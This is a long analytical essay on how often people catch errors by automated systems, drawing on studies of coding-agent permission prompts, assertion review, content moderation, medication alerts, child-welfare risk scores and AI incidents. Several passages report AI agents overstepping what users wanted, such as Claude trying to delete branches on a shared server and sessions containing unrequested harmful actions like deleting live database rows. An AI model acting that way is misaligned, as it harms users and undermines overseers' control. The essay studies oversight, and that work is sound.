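Nobody asked the testers to predict whether they would refuse, so the experiment shows only what they did. Surveys are a poor substitute for those predictions, but the comparison is still useful. In April, 36% of respondents in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* said they review everything before an agent acts. If 36% of the testers had worked that way, and had recognised a clearly dangerous command when they read it, at least 36% would have refused, which is 22 points more than actually did.

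The 22-point difference is a reason to suspect that some people who say they review everything don't read every command. They may sincerely think of glancing at a prompt and clicking "approve" as reviewing it. The difference is not an intervention gap, though, because the respondents and the testers were different people with different things at stake.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command. With more than a thousand testers, the average is precise to within about two percentage points, but it doesn't show how individual testers differ. One tester in seven might read every prompt, or all of them might read about one prompt in seven. Choosing careful reviewers could help an employer only in the first case.

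The experiment also doesn't show how people behave once the classifier has taken over approvals. After a block, Claude Code usually looks for a safer route or asks the user for approval, and after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to manual prompts. The commands that reach the user this way are more likely to be dangerous than ordinary ones, and the testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier had blocked. Users might read a rare prompt that follows a block far more carefully than one of many routine prompts. If they don't, they could approve many of the actions the classifier had just blocked.

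### When reviewers have to give a verdict

A tester could approve a command without reading it. Two other experiments asked people to judge whether each item was correct, which mostly ensured that they completed the first stage, looking at the item. These reviewers caught about half the errors.

#### Short statements about code

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which should be easier than reviewing a whole program. An assertion is a line of code that states something that must be true of a program's result, and the program stops with an error if it isn't. Some researchers have proposed that people could check AI-written assertions instead of reading all the AI-written code. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an assertion, and said whether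 the assertion described the function correctly. Half of the assertions were wrong.

The programmers caught 49% of the incorrect assertions and needlessly overrode 26% of the correct ones, so they could tell the two apart to some degree, but not well. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions, and it was no higher when they were right. Their confidence ratings would therefore have been almost no help in deciding which answers to recheck.

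The hardest case involved a function that lists the elements two lists have in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion did not remove duplicates. If one list contained the number 1 twice and the other once, the function would correctly return a single 1, but the assertion would pass only if it returned two. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

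Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten other programmers to think aloud while they judged assertions, and the results suggest one reason for the misses. The most direct way to expose a faulty assertion is to find a counterexample. The programmers mostly did this to confirm a suspicion that an assertion was wrong, and were less likely to test one that looked right. This is consistent with the timing in the main experiment, where participants took 123 seconds on average to recognise an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake.

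Some of the assertions came with a comment in plain English, but participants were no more accurate with a comment than without one, even when the comment was exact. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required led to lower accuracy than exact comments and higher confidence than no comment at all. Experience made no detectable difference, although skill seemed to matter in the 36-person experiment.

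If anything, the 49% is too high for everyday work. Half of the assertions were wrong, and Kaufman and colleagues removed some of the hastiest reviewing by excluding people who failed attention checks and discarding answers given in under 20 seconds.

#### Answers from an agent that uses a browser

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people use a computer-use agent's trace to find errors. The agent carries out tasks by operating a web browser, and the trace is a step-by-step record of its actions, with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

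In the first, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common fault, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none arrived at the correct figure. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but didn't act, saying, "I'm just gonna trust it."

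Other misses were harder to call failures. One participant asked for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had returned five of the six, and decided that five was "probably good enough". This is a missed error under a strict catch rate, even though the participant was content with the result.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the trace. People found 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, which may explain part of the difference. But participants who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. This fits the result, because a flowchart shows the process but hides mistakes in the individual steps. The developers who judged an agent's work by its plan risked missing mistakes for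 the same reason.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions and tested it against the ordinary trace. Each of 12 new participants used each interface to judge four answers, two of which were wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new interface. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. Accuracy was higher with the new interface only because participants rejected none of the correct answers, compared with two when using the ordinary trace.

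Participants found errors faster with the new interface, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. They were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, with an average confidence of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary trace. There were only 11 such mistakes with each, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. One possible cause is that the new interface put a green check mark beside each requirement the agent reported meeting, even if the agent was wrong.

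#### What a verdict costs

The three experiments used very different tasks, so the differences between their catch rates can't all come from whether people had to give a verdict:

| What people checked | Verdict on correctness required | Catch rate | Correct items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous command among routine prompts | No | 13.6% | Not reported |
| AI-written assertions | Yes | 49% | 26% |
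| A browser agent's answers, both interfaces | Yes | 54% | 4% |

Making people look probably still has some effect, but it takes time. Participants spent about two minutes on each assertion and almost four on each of the agent's answers. At two minutes per prompt, a developer who faced 100 permission prompts in a day would need more than three hours to answer them. Many prompts are simple and need only a few seconds, but the user has to read each one to find out whether it is simple.

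Some of the people who checked the browser agent's answers doubted that they would make the same effort in ordinary life. In the third study they could search the web, and many did the task themselves to see if the agent was right. One admitted to being able to "shut [their] brain off" with such systems, and another, faced with a long list of requirements, predicted, "I would check some". These remarks aren't measured forecasts, but they are much more modest than people's predictions about resisting an unethical experimenter. The participants had just found out how much work checking takes, and they were predicting whether they would check for problems rather than whether they would act on them.

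## Studies of flagging and review in content moderation

Social media companies use software to find and remove posts that break the law or their own rules, and both users and paid moderators can correct it. Users flag posts that the software has left up, and appeal when it removes their own. Moderators review some of the software's decisions and confirm or reverse them. Results for one group can't be applied to the other, because moderators have to make a decision about each post they review, while a user who flags nothing may have scrolled past without reading.

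### Users who notice abuse and don't step in

Ohio State University's *Cyberbystanders* (2015) describes an experiment by Kelly Dillon and Brad Bushman in which 221 students filled in personality surveys with a chat window open. The students believed they were testing the chat. A "chat monitor", who was supposed to help people with the survey, insulted a participant having trouble with it. Both the monitor and the victim were following a script.

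About 68% of the students said afterwards that they had noticed the abuse, and 10% of those confronted the monitor or helped the victim. So out of every 100 students, 32 missed the abuse, about 61 noticed it but did not step in, and about seven stepped in. A second release, Ohio State University's *Online Bullying*, puts the number of students at 241 and reports that 10.4% of all of them intervened, which would change the last two figures to about 58 and 10. In both versions, far more students noticed the abuse without stepping in than missed it. The coding experiment with 36 programmers had the opposite result. The programmers failed to recognise 41 of 71 silent defects, but left only four of those they recognised unfixed. This may be because insults are easier to notice than silent defects, but confronting someone is more awkward than fixing code.

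The figure for noticing is self-reported. Some students who had watched and done nothing may have said that they hadn't noticed, in which case even more of the loss came at the last stage. Many told the researchers that they wished they had stepped in, or had wanted to but weren't sure what to do. They said this after learning what the study was about, so it is weak evidence of what they had intended.

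At the end, the researchers asked everyone to grade the monitor and say whether they would recommend the chat. Nearly 70% of those who had noticed the abuse without responding gave bad marks or advised against using it. They made up about 43 of every 100 students, six times as many as had stepped in. Giving a bad grade is more like flagging than confronting someone is, because it is private and takes a few seconds. But the students did so only when asked for a grade on a form, after the abuse was over.

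Surveys give a higher figure for intervention. A 2018 press release on Newswise cites findings that 66% of Americans have seen someone bullied online and 35% say they have responded in some way. This is consistent with Dillon and Bushman's 10%, because someone who steps in once and ignores nine other incidents can truthfully say they have responded, even though their catch rate is 10%.

Dominic DiFranzo and colleagues at Cornell University built a working imitation of a social network for photographs of food. Nearly 300 people used it and came across four bullying messages. Some users could see how large their audience was and knew that the site notified others of each post they read. These users intervened more often, and the researchers think this is because they felt personally responsible for dealing with the abuse. On most sites, nobody can tell who has read an abusive post and moved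 on, so people who do nothing don't risk being judged for it.

In *To Help or Not to Help*, Chinese students with a stronger intention to intervene in cyberbullying were more likely to do so. This correlation doesn't rule out a large gap between how often students intend to intervene and how often they do. If every student intervened exactly a third as often as they intended, intention would predict behaviour perfectly, but two thirds of the intended interventions would never happen.

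### Users who get help from an AI system

Later experiments added AI to the platform. In Newswise's *Users Question AI's Ability to Moderate Online Harassment*, nearly 400 people tried out what they thought was a new social network and saw how it had moderated a harassing comment. The site attributed the decision to an AI system, to other users or to no one. Participants questioned decisions attributed to AI more than the others, but only when the comment was ambiguous. The finding concerns trust and doesn't show how often anyone would have flagged a wrong decision.

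Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, measured behaviour directly. They gave 450 people in Germany a feed of 12 posts, two of which broke German criminal law. To report a post, participants had to choose the legal category it fell under, such as hate speech or incitement to crime. One group had no AI help. A second saw a single category suggested by an AI system, with a short rationale. A third saw arguments for and against several categories. In both AI groups, the AI favoured the right category for one illegal post and a wrong one for the other.

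| What the AI showed | Correct category when the AI was right | Correct category when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a rationale | 87% | 46% |
| Arguments for and against several categories | 82% | 74% |

The two illegal posts were versions of the same case, and the researchers varied whether the correct or the faulty advice came first. Differences in difficulty therefore explain much less of the 41-point drop in the first row than they might in Dratsch's experiment, where the wrong suggestions came with different mammograms from the correct ones. Carelessness is also unlikely to explain the whole drop, because participants could more than double their pay by categorising posts correctly and giving good reasons.

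The arguments for and against seem to have helped participants a great deal, even though the wrong category still had the stronger case on the screen. It is less clear why they helped, because many of the other categories had only minimal or placeholder arguments, so participants were not comparing equally developed arguments. The benefit was limited to choosing the category. When the AI favoured an overly broad category, 92% of the people who saw arguments chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw one suggestion, a difference that could be due to chance.

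People were more likely to accept a mistake when it named a neighbouring category, such as incitement in place of hate speech, than when it named one from an irrelevant part of the law. The 46% may be slightly below the true catch rate because, as in Dratsch's experiment, choosing a different wrong answer counts as a miss. The figure doesn't show how many users would have reported the posts in ordinary browsing. The experiment also doesn't give a fair rate of needless flags, because Sekwenz and colleagues excluded people for reporting harmless posts.

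### Disagreement about what should come down

Researchers know the right answer in most experiments with planted errors, but in moderation, people who read the same comment can disagree about whether leaving it up is an error. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, compared three judgements of ten real comments from the news site AOL: the AI system's initial decision, a paid moderator's final decision, and the votes of 863 registered users who saw neither decision. The comments were typical examples of threats, hate speech, personal attacks, sexual content and doxxing (exposing someone's private details).

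Users voted to leave the ten comments up 66% of the time. The moderators had blocked five of them, and the published counts imply that users voted to remove those five 38% of the time and the other five 30% of the time. If the moderators were always right, the users' catch rate would be 38% and their rate of needless votes to remove would be 30%, so they could hardly tell which comments should be removed.

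In about 23% of all votes, users agreed that the comment was uncivil but thought removal would go too far. In roughly another 25%, they said it wasn't toxic. Users in the first set of votes noticed the problem but didn't judge it serious enough to remove the comment. That judgment is the third stage, which the experiments on obedience could not separate from acting. A platform that assumes users overlooked every violation they didn't flag will therefore mistake some deliberate tolerance for inattention. Barnoy doesn't treat the moderators' decisions as the correct ones, since moderators apply a company's policy and users have no duty to. The users also saw each comment without the conversation around it, which may have made some of them reluctant to remove it.

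### Paid moderators and wrong labels

The same ten comments show that paid moderators do overrule AI. The system published seven immediately and sent them to a moderator for checking, and moderators took down three. It held the other three for approval, and moderators published one. Moderators therefore reversed four of the ten decisions, but this rate isn't comparable to the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, because the comments were chosen to represent violations and a moderator's normal queue may contain many more routine cases. Without an independent standard, nobody can tell in how many of the six agreements the AI and the moderator were both wrong.

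Calculating a catch rate requires labels that are known to be wrong. The closest experiment had people classify news articles instead of moderating posts. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), participants first chose a label, then saw an AI model's label and could change their answer. When the AI's label was wrong, the share of participants who agreed with the reference label fell from 26% to 18%. When it was right, the share rose from 68% to 76%. Participants became more confident in both cases.

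Deference to the AI explains only a small part of the final figure of 18%. Participants had already got 74% of the answers wrong before they saw the AI's label, and seeing it raised that to 82%. As in the dermatology experiment, people and the AI tended to get the same items wrong. If moderators resemble these participants, persuading them to trust the AI less would recover a small part of what they miss. Catching the rest would require better knowledge of the rules or more information about the case.

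Good advice doesn't necessarily correct a moderator's own errors. In *Power Echoes* (2026), 50 people settled online disputes in which one side was more powerful than the other. The researchers gave some of them suggestions based on real moderators' judgements but presented as coming from AI. Participants who received these suggestions still showed the same biases towards the powerful side. The suggestions were deliberately good, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people catch bad ones.

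ForkLog, summarising interviews by Bloomberg, writes that 12 of 13 moderators found their work harder after their companies introduced AI. One said that the AI was wrong 80% of the time and added, "We don't even look at its suggestions". A moderator who ignores the suggestions can't be misled by them, but may still miss the same posts as the AI for other reasons. The 80% figure is one person's impression, and moderators with complaints may be more willing to talk to a journalist.

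There seems to be no study comparing how often paid moderators say they would reverse a wrong AI label with how often they do. The interviews contain a few self-reports and Barnoy's data contain a few decisions, but the two sources cover different people on different platforms.

### How targets can make a reversal costly

A moderator who is sure that the AI is wrong may have a reason to confirm its decision anyway. Suppose an employer expects 800 decisions in an eight-hour shift, or one every 36 seconds. Confirming the AI's decision takes 30 seconds, while reversing it takes two minutes because the moderator has to select a rule and write a reason. Confirming all 800 would leave 80 minutes. Each reversal takes 90 seconds longer than a confirmation, so the moderator would have time for 53. A moderator who found more errors than that would have to miss the target or confirm some of them.

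The number of correct reversals could easily exceed 53. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined the 0.5% of tweets that AI models rated most hateful and found that, on average, 38% were offensive but not hate speech. At that rate, 304 of the AI's labels in a queue of 800 posts would need reversing, and the moderator would have time for about one in six of them. The paper also simulated review by people and AI together and concluded that platforms' reported staffing is too small to achieve high moderation rates, which would take roughly 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic. Hiring more moderators would relieve the pressure, but a company that doesn't hire them has a reason to set high targets.

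The times in this example are invented, but there is some evidence that resisting a wrong suggestion takes longer. In an experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, people using the version that better protected them from wrong advice took a median of 236 seconds to decide when the AI was right, compared with 204 seconds for those shown a single suggestion. A quota would penalise reviewers for those extra 32 seconds on every report, including the majority where they didn't change the answer.

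Quality scores can discourage reversals in another way. Suppose an auditor rechecks a sample of decisions and the moderator gains a point for each one that matches the auditor's. Let *c* be the moderator's confidence that the AI is wrong, and *s* the share of the AI's errors that the auditor would repeat. If the auditor always agrees with the AI when it is right, a reversal will match the auditor's decision with probability *c*(1 − *s*). Reversing improves the expected score only if this exceeds one half:

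c > 1 ÷ (2 × (1 − s))

If the auditor is perfect, the moderator should reverse the AI's decision whenever they think it is more likely wrong than right. If the auditor repeats 30% of the AI's errors, the moderator should reverse only when at least 71% sure that the AI is wrong. If the auditor repeats half of the errors, reversing never improves the moderator's expected score, even when the moderator is certain. Reversing also never helps if the score measures only agreement with the AI.

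Auditors have reasons to repeat the AI's errors. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out that the people who measure a moderation system often share its rulebook, training and tools. If they all misread a rule in the same way, the audit won't reveal the error, and a moderator who reads the rule correctly will be marked down. The paper's arithmetic can't show how strongly moderators respond to such incentives.

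### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to file a statement of reasons for each moderation decision in a public database and to publish regular summary reports. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million of these statements from eight platforms for the second half of 2025. TikTok filed 169 million and marked 91% of them as fully automated, or about 154 million decisions at a rate of more than 800,000 a day.

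Platforms don't count automated decisions consistently, so an overall total would mean little. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their summary reports but marked none of their individual decisions as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as made without automation, even though it typically acted on the day the content appeared. Counts of actions that followed users' reports of illegal content are also inconsistent. Snapchat filed 1,755,538 such actions in the database but listed 2,961 in its summary.

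Platforms must also publish how accurate their automated systems are. Facebook reported a precision of 96%, so 4% of the system's positive decisions were wrong, and a recall of 52%, so the system found about half of the content it should have. Users and moderators would have to find the other 48%, and recall doesn't measure how much of it they do find. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements, so platforms, or even departments within a platform, may be measuring different things.

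The summaries also cover the outcomes of user appeals, but the share of appeals that succeed doesn't show how well human review works. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users appeal 60,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 30,000, or half of those appealed. If 40,000 of the removals were wrong, the appeals process corrected 75% of the errors. If 200,000 were wrong, it corrected 15%. The reversal rate is 50% in both cases because it depends on who appeals. Some people with a good case don't bother, and others appeal with a hopeless one. The rate also leaves out harmful posts that the software wrongly left up.

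Agarwal and colleagues show that appeals can still establish a minimum number of errors. In their example, a platform aims for at most 3% of its removals to be wrong, makes a million removals, and reverses 47,000 of them on appeal. At least 4.7% were therefore wrong, whatever made people appeal, so the platform missed its target. This conclusion would fail only if more than 36% of the reversals were not admissions of error, for example because the platform restored posts out of goodwill or after seeing new evidence. But calculating a catch rate also requires the number of wrongful removals that nobody appealed, which this method doesn't provide.

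The law makes even this limited check difficult for outsiders because it doesn't define accuracy or require platforms to declare a target in advance. A platform could therefore calculate its accuracy from the outcome of complaints, and it would report perfect accuracy if its users gave up appealing.

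## Records of deployed systems

Hospitals, software companies and public agencies keep records of how people respond to machines at work. These decisions have real consequences, and the records can cover far more of them than an experiment can. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) covers 18 months of prescribing in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. Doctors entered 748,339 drug orders, received 102,887 automatic warnings, and dismissed 63.8% of the warnings.

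Records like these rarely include an independent judgment of whether each output was correct. Two clinicians checked a sample of Yoo's cases to confirm whether the doctor had dismissed the warning, but they did not assess whether the warning was right. Doctors dismissed 57% of the warnings about the most urgent patients and 69% of those about the least urgent. The doctors may have read more carefully when a patient was very ill, or the warnings may have been right more often for those patients; the log is consistent with both.

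### Medication warnings

When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software may warn that the dose is too high, that the patient is allergic to the drug, or that it interacts badly with another one. A doctor who goes ahead anyway *overrides* the alert. This reverses the roles in most AI oversight, because the program checks the person.

A doctor is right to dismiss a false warning, but one who dismisses every warning unread will also dismiss all the false ones, along with the correct ones. A high override rate is therefore not a sign of vigilance against machine errors. Dismissing a warning lets the doctor get on with the job, just as approving a permission prompt does for a programmer. The same habit could produce a high override rate in a hospital and a high approval rate in a software company, even though overriding looks like defying the machine and approving looks like deferring to it.

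*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which average alert override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. In the studies that assessed the overrides, experts, usually pharmacists, judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate.

The override rate is a poor measure of decision quality, as one of the reviewed studies shows. Doctors dismissed 77% of allergy warnings and 78% of warnings about patients' kidney function, but experts judged 92% of the allergy dismissals appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones. Five of the 23 studies looked at harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate dismissals to more adverse drug effects.

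Doctors often gave "will monitor" as their reason for going ahead, one of the most common reasons recorded, meaning that they would watch the patient for side effects. They were predicting their own behaviour, at work and with a particular patient. A hospital could use its ordinary records to compare these predictions with the blood tests the doctors later ordered.

#### When most warnings are wrong

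Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, show why dismissing so many warnings can be sensible. At the same Seoul hospital, a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse examined the medical records behind 382 warnings. They judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically appropriate, because the software applied fixed rules regardless of the patient's condition.

| Warning | Total | Doctor dismissed it | Doctor followed it | Unclear |
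|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 28 | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| Not appropriate | 354 | 340 | 8 | 6 |

The doctors followed 46% of the appropriate warnings and about 2% of the others, so they could tell the two kinds apart to some degree, but they still dismissed more than half of the appropriate ones. The reviewers approved of the doctors' response in 92.4% of cases. A doctor who dismissed every warning unread would have been right in 92.7%, because so few warnings were appropriate. Overall accuracy therefore can't show whether a doctor is reading the warnings.

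The 7.3% doesn't apply to medication warnings in general, because Park and colleagues chose 20 warnings that doctors often dismissed, expecting them to be less relevant. The three reviewers also disagreed fairly often before settling on a verdict, especially about whether the doctor had responded well.

The medical records also showed that the hospital's log overstated how often doctors heeded warnings. The log listed 182 of the 382 warnings as heeded because doctors had changed or withdrawn the order, but in at least 155 of these cases the patient got the identical prescription within 48 hours. Park and colleagues counted these as overrides, which brought the override rate to 92.9%. Yoo's 63.8% comes from logs at the same hospital. If doctors reissued orders equally often in the cases Yoo studied, the true rate would be about 95%, but this is a rough guess because Park's sample left out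 the warnings that doctors usually accept.

### Observing prescribers and then asking them why

Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, watched prescribers at work and then interviewed them. In late 2016, two pharmacy students spent about 95 hours observing 18 professionals on three cardiac wards of a London teaching hospital. The study records what prescribers did and how they later explained it. It includes no forecasts of their behaviour, and the interviewers did not ask how often prescribers thought they overrode alerts.

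The study's abstract says that prescribers overrode 69% of 199 alerts. The body of the paper describes only 119 alerts, and its tables show that prescribers overrode 77 of them, or 65%:

| Alert | Overridden during ward rounds | Overridden at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Review an antibiotic | 31 of 41 (76%) | 26 of 44 (59%) |
| Assess the risk of blood clots | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 19 (32%) |
| Both | 45 of 56 (80%) | 32 of 63 (51%) |

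The interviews explain the large difference for blood clots. On a ward round, a senior doctor makes the decisions while a junior colleague types in the orders and tries to keep up. The alert prompted the junior to complete a full risk assessment before prescribing anything, but staff normally did these assessments in the afternoon. One staff member described the alert as almost "set up to not be successful".

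Many of these overrides may therefore have been postponements. If a prescriber dismissed an alert in the morning and completed the assessment when it reappeared, the students recorded one override and one alert acted on. Bell and colleagues did not assess whether any of the overrides were clinically appropriate, so their study doesn't show how much of the 65% was sensible delay and how much was dangerous oversight.

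Some prescribers knew they had stopped paying attention to alerts. One described "clicking without sometimes looking" when entering many drugs at once. Inattention can also stop a correct order. The same prescriber once forgot to select the override option, so a patient's potassium replacement never went through.

People can sincerely value a type of warning and still dismiss most of the ones they see. Almost everyone who discussed the allergy alert called it helpful and important, but no allergy alert appeared during the study's 95 hours, so the study can't show whether they would have heeded one. In the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, doctors dismissed between 46% and 95% of allergy warnings, mostly for reasons experts accepted.

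The prescribers also knew that the students were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

### Permission prompts in everyday use

Anthropic has twice published the share of permission prompts that Claude Code users approve. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put it at 93% in March 2026, and Anthropic reported 97% in August. If both figures cover the same kinds of request, users went from refusing 70 prompts in 1,000 to refusing 30. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users became less attentive or the agent proposed fewer commands that they didn't want.

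#### Why users reject more plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve. Users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the refusal rate for permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that they scrutinise plans more. Plans may be easier to scrutinise because they set out the whole approach at once, and users can compare it with what they wanted. The effects of a single command may be hard to work out from its text.

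But the whole difference in rejection rates could come from the content of plans and commands. A plan contains many choices, and a user may reject it without finding an error, because they prefer another design or have thought of something to add. Most commands are routine steps in a job the user has already requested. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands were unwanted, a perfectly attentive user would reject them at the reported rates.

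The 39% shows that users don't approve everything by reflex. It also fits the interviews with experienced developers, who did much of their oversight before the agent started. But it doesn't measure the share of bad plans that users catch.

#### Users who switch the prompts off

The 97% covers only the prompts that users saw, and many users have turned some prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

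Users can also write rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had done so, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Nearly all of these users had at least one very broad rule. For example, a rule that allows any Python command lets the agent do almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them to someone else.

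Running sessions without prompts or with broad rules lowers the catch rate without changing the approval rate. Suppose users refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands when prompted, as Anthropic's testers did. If a quarter of sessions have no prompts and dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, users stop only about 10% of them overall. Broad rules in the remaining sessions would lower that share further.

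Anthropic's figures imply that 38% of users have never skipped the checks or clicked "don't ask again". In Stack Overflow's April poll, 36% of respondents said that they review everything before an agent acts. The two groups are different and the close match may be a coincidence, but people can probably report fairly accurately whether they leave the prompts on, because they only have to remember a setting. Reporting how carefully they read the prompts is harder, because they would have to remember hundreds of brief moments, including those when they weren't paying attention.

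#### Adding a verdict to the log

Anthropic has also tried to find out which harmful actions its users failed to stop. It had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, in which a classifier makes the decisions.

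This is evidence that people let harmful actions through when real work is at stake, which the experiment with testers couldn't show. It is weaker evidence that the classifier does better, because users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier. The figures also don't give a catch rate, since they count sessions with harmful actions and leave out the actions that users refused.

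Anthropic also collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and used them to test an early version of the classifier. Each case was included because the employee had refused the action or because it was flagged afterwards. The share of these actions that employees refused would be a rough catch rate for known errors, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

The classifier missed 17% of these cases, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (outdated copies of a project's code), and it tried to delete copies on a shared server. The user may have meant only those on their own computer. The classifier has to infer what the user meant, so a user who reads the prompt has an advantage in catching this kind of error.

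On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the same version blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

### Child-welfare screeners and wrong risk scores

The strongest evidence that people can resist a machine's errors at work comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect need an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that used administrative records to score the risk in each case from 1 to 20. It labelled the cases with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate one.

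A technical fault then caused the program to calculate some scores from wrong inputs, often zeros in place of the correct values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made up to the end of 2017. The fault had much the same effect as planted errors, but it was unintentional and involved real families.

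Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those given the label by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong labels and less than 34% of the correct ones.

Workers did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They were about equally likely to investigate cases that should have carried the mandatory label whatever score appeared on the screen, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The results of the investigations also supported the workers' judgement. In the 11-to-15 group, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

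#### Why the screeners could correct the scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues point to several likely reasons. The workers heard the call itself and could look up the original records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed, so staff hired later might not have done as well. The program gave a score without any explanation, which may have helped, because workers given a neat summary of the evidence might not have opened the records.

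These workers could also correct an error without noticing it. A call worker could hear a caller describe a child in danger and decide to investigate without ever realising that the score was wrong, whereas a lawyer reviewing an invented citation has to discover that the case doesn't exist. This makes the call workers' system a good example for designers of oversight where reviewers can form their own judgement, but it provides little evidence about tasks where reviewers have only the AI's output.

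The workers apparently never discovered the fault itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have if the program had displayed its inputs. They protected some families by correcting individual decisions, but the program kept producing wrong scores for others.

#### How strong a counterexample it is

A catch rate of 43% for wrong labels is similar to the rates in several experiments. Programmers fixed 39% of the silent defects in one experiment and caught 49% of the incorrect assertions in another. The hotline stands out because its workers corrected errors in both directions while doing their regular jobs, even when an override required a supervisor's approval.

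The catch rate is also uncertain because a label counted as wrong if it didn't match the program's own recalculated score, whether or not the child was safe. A case that should have scored just below the threshold was probably still worrying, and workers may have been right to investigate it. We also don't know how often workers would have investigated the mislabelled cases without a score, because De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't reproduce the fault for earlier calls. The program did influence decisions. Before its introduction, workers investigated 58% of the cases that met the mandatory threshold, compared with 71% afterwards.

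Nobody asked the workers in advance how often they would override a wrong score, so the study supplies only the behaviour.

### Judges and risk scores

Judges in some American courts see a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again if released before trial. Supporters of these scores expected a sharp and lasting fall in jail populations. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, later studies found no fall or a much smaller one, largely because judges varied widely in how often they followed the scores. Unlike the forecasters in the robot guide experiment, the supporters expected people to defer to the system more than they did.

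More overriding did not necessarily mean better oversight. In Kentucky, judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones, which contributed to a wider racial gap in detention. Mistaken overrides are also hard to identify, because when a judge jails someone with a low score, nobody finds out whether that person would have come to court.

Research on sentencing in Maryland avoids part of this problem, because people had made mistakes when calculating the recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high by mistake, but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences. The Greek teachers corrected harsh grades less fully when they came from an AI than when they came from a colleague. The direction of an error seems to matter in both settings, though which direction people tolerate may depend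 on the task and on who they think made the mistake. Since the Maryland errors were human, the result shows how judges treat faulty recommendations in general.

### Incidents in which nobody stopped the system

A judge who ignores a risk score changes one decision but doesn't stop the scoring system. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined how often anyone stops a harmful system altogether. He used 1,400 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two language models classified the entries independently, and he settled their disagreements. AI was central to the harm in 1,213 of the incidents. In 972 of these (80%), nobody and nothing stopped the system.

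In 632 of the 972 incidents, a stop was conceivable but the means or the authority to carry it out was missing, so a more determined reviewer would have made no difference. The other 340 are more relevant because someone could have stopped the system and didn't. Perez's counts imply that a stop was available in 580 incidents overall and that someone or something used it in about 240 of them, or 41%.

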